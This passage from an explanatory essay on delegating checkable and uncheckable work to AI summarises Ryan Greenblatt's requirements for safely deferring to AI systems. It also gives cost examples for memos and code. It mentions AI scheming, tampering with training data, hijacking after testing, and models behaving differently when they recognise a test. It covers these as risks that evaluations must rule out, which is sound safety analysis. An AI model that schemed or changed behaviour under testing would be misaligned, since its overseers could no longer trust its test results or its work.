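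He proposes automating the easier groups first and using that labour to improve the evaluation of the hardest. A safety team could do this on a small scale by having AI agents run thousands of easily scored planted-error tests to find out which reviewers it can rely on for memos. The team would learn a good deal about how well reviewers catch missed citations and wrong sums, but less about how well they catch poor judgement, because somebody would first have to plant examples of it and agree that they were poor.

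### Relying on AI for work nobody can check

Deferring to AIs is the most extreme form of delegation, and it depends almost entirely on process checking because people can't judge the results. In *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (February 2026), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research considers what would be required to defer to AI systems that take over safety research and strategy during very fast AI progress. He says that people could also defer task by task, for example by keeping strategic decisions and handing over the rest.

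Greenblatt's main requirement for deferring to AI systems is that they aren't scheming. They must also be about as capable as top human experts, including at making judgements on confusing questions with little feedback, and must apply that ability to what people want. They have to remain reliable through the equivalent of years or decades of work. He recommends deferring to systems only slightly more capable than the job requires, because he expects more capable ones to be harder to align and more likely to scheme.

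He would establish this in stages. Developers first have to rule out anything that would make tests of the AI's behaviour misleading. This includes scheming, tampering with the training data, attacks that take control of the AI after testing, and the AI behaving differently because it recognises a test. Developers then build the tests and improve the system without overfitting to them.

Tests are hard to design for work that people can't check. Greenblatt suggests testing the AI in a different field that people understand better, and restricting what it learns about that field in training, so that people can see whether it makes real progress. Research groups could also test it on their unpublished findings, which it can't have memorised. Another idea is to leave forecasting out of its training and then ask it to forecast as well as it can. Forecasts can be scored, and good forecasting takes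 some of the same abilities as strategy.

Developers can also run large trials. If the AI systems were going to work for five months after the handover at 50 times human speed, a one-month trial would cover about four years of human work. But people might need many months or years to judge the results, so developers could train versions of the AI under weaker supervision and examine them with the best checks available. If these versions behave much worse, the real system will probably fail on work that no one can supervise. If the quality of supervision makes little difference, there is some reason to trust the real system on that work.

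Greenblatt guesses that after a good start, which is the hardest part, the AI systems would have a better than 90% chance of managing the risks with a small lead over other developers, such as a month. He mostly sets aside scheming in the post, though he considers it a large part of the difficulty. He doesn't expect the tests to give high assurance, and he would much prefer to have more time, since doing all this in a few months would probably be "a huge mess". If time ran out, he would defer to the AI systems once his best guess was that this beat the alternatives, even if it was still extremely risky.

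A ministry or a small research group can't meet these requirements by itself. It doesn't control how the developer trains the model, and it has few ways to detect scheming. It can run its own trials on unpublished memos and ask for the results of outside tests, but for a question like whether to allow the release of a dangerous system, these measures fall far short of what Greenblatt describes.

### Doing it by hand, using only the ideas, or leaving it undone

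Sometimes the best response is to do the work without AI. A team that writes the authentication change by hand spends only about three hours more than one that delegates it, and ends up with an engineer who understands the code.

The AI can still contribute ideas. After writing her own list, the adviser could ask it for twenty options or objections she might have missed. She accepts none of them on the AI's authority, so a bad one wastes only the couple of minutes she spends thinking about it. Suppose, as before, that one memo in five omits an important option, that she overlooks half of these omissions, and that each one she overlooks wastes 1,000 hours. If the AI's suggestions expose a quarter of the omissions she would have overlooked, they save an average of 25 hours per memo, and considering them takes about 40 minutes. The figures are invented, but they show why very unreliable output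 can be worth having when nobody depends on it. The danger is that she could mistake the twenty suggestions for a complete list.

A task can also be worth less than the time it takes, whether the AI or a person does it. Suppose a memo is worth 20 hours to the ministry. The AI's version succeeds 60% of the time, so it provides 12 hours of value on average, but checking it takes 14 hours. The adviser's own version provides the full 20 hours of value but takes 32 hours. The ministry should drop the memo or ask a narrower question that it can answer in less time.

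Leaving safety work undone can also have serious consequences. Sumner says his team would never have done the port by hand, and the realistic alternative was to keep fixing the same kinds of bug indefinitely. A company that lacks the resources to check a security patch may be able to switch off the vulnerable feature until it can. If users don't need the feature much, that is better than shipping a fix that nobody understands.
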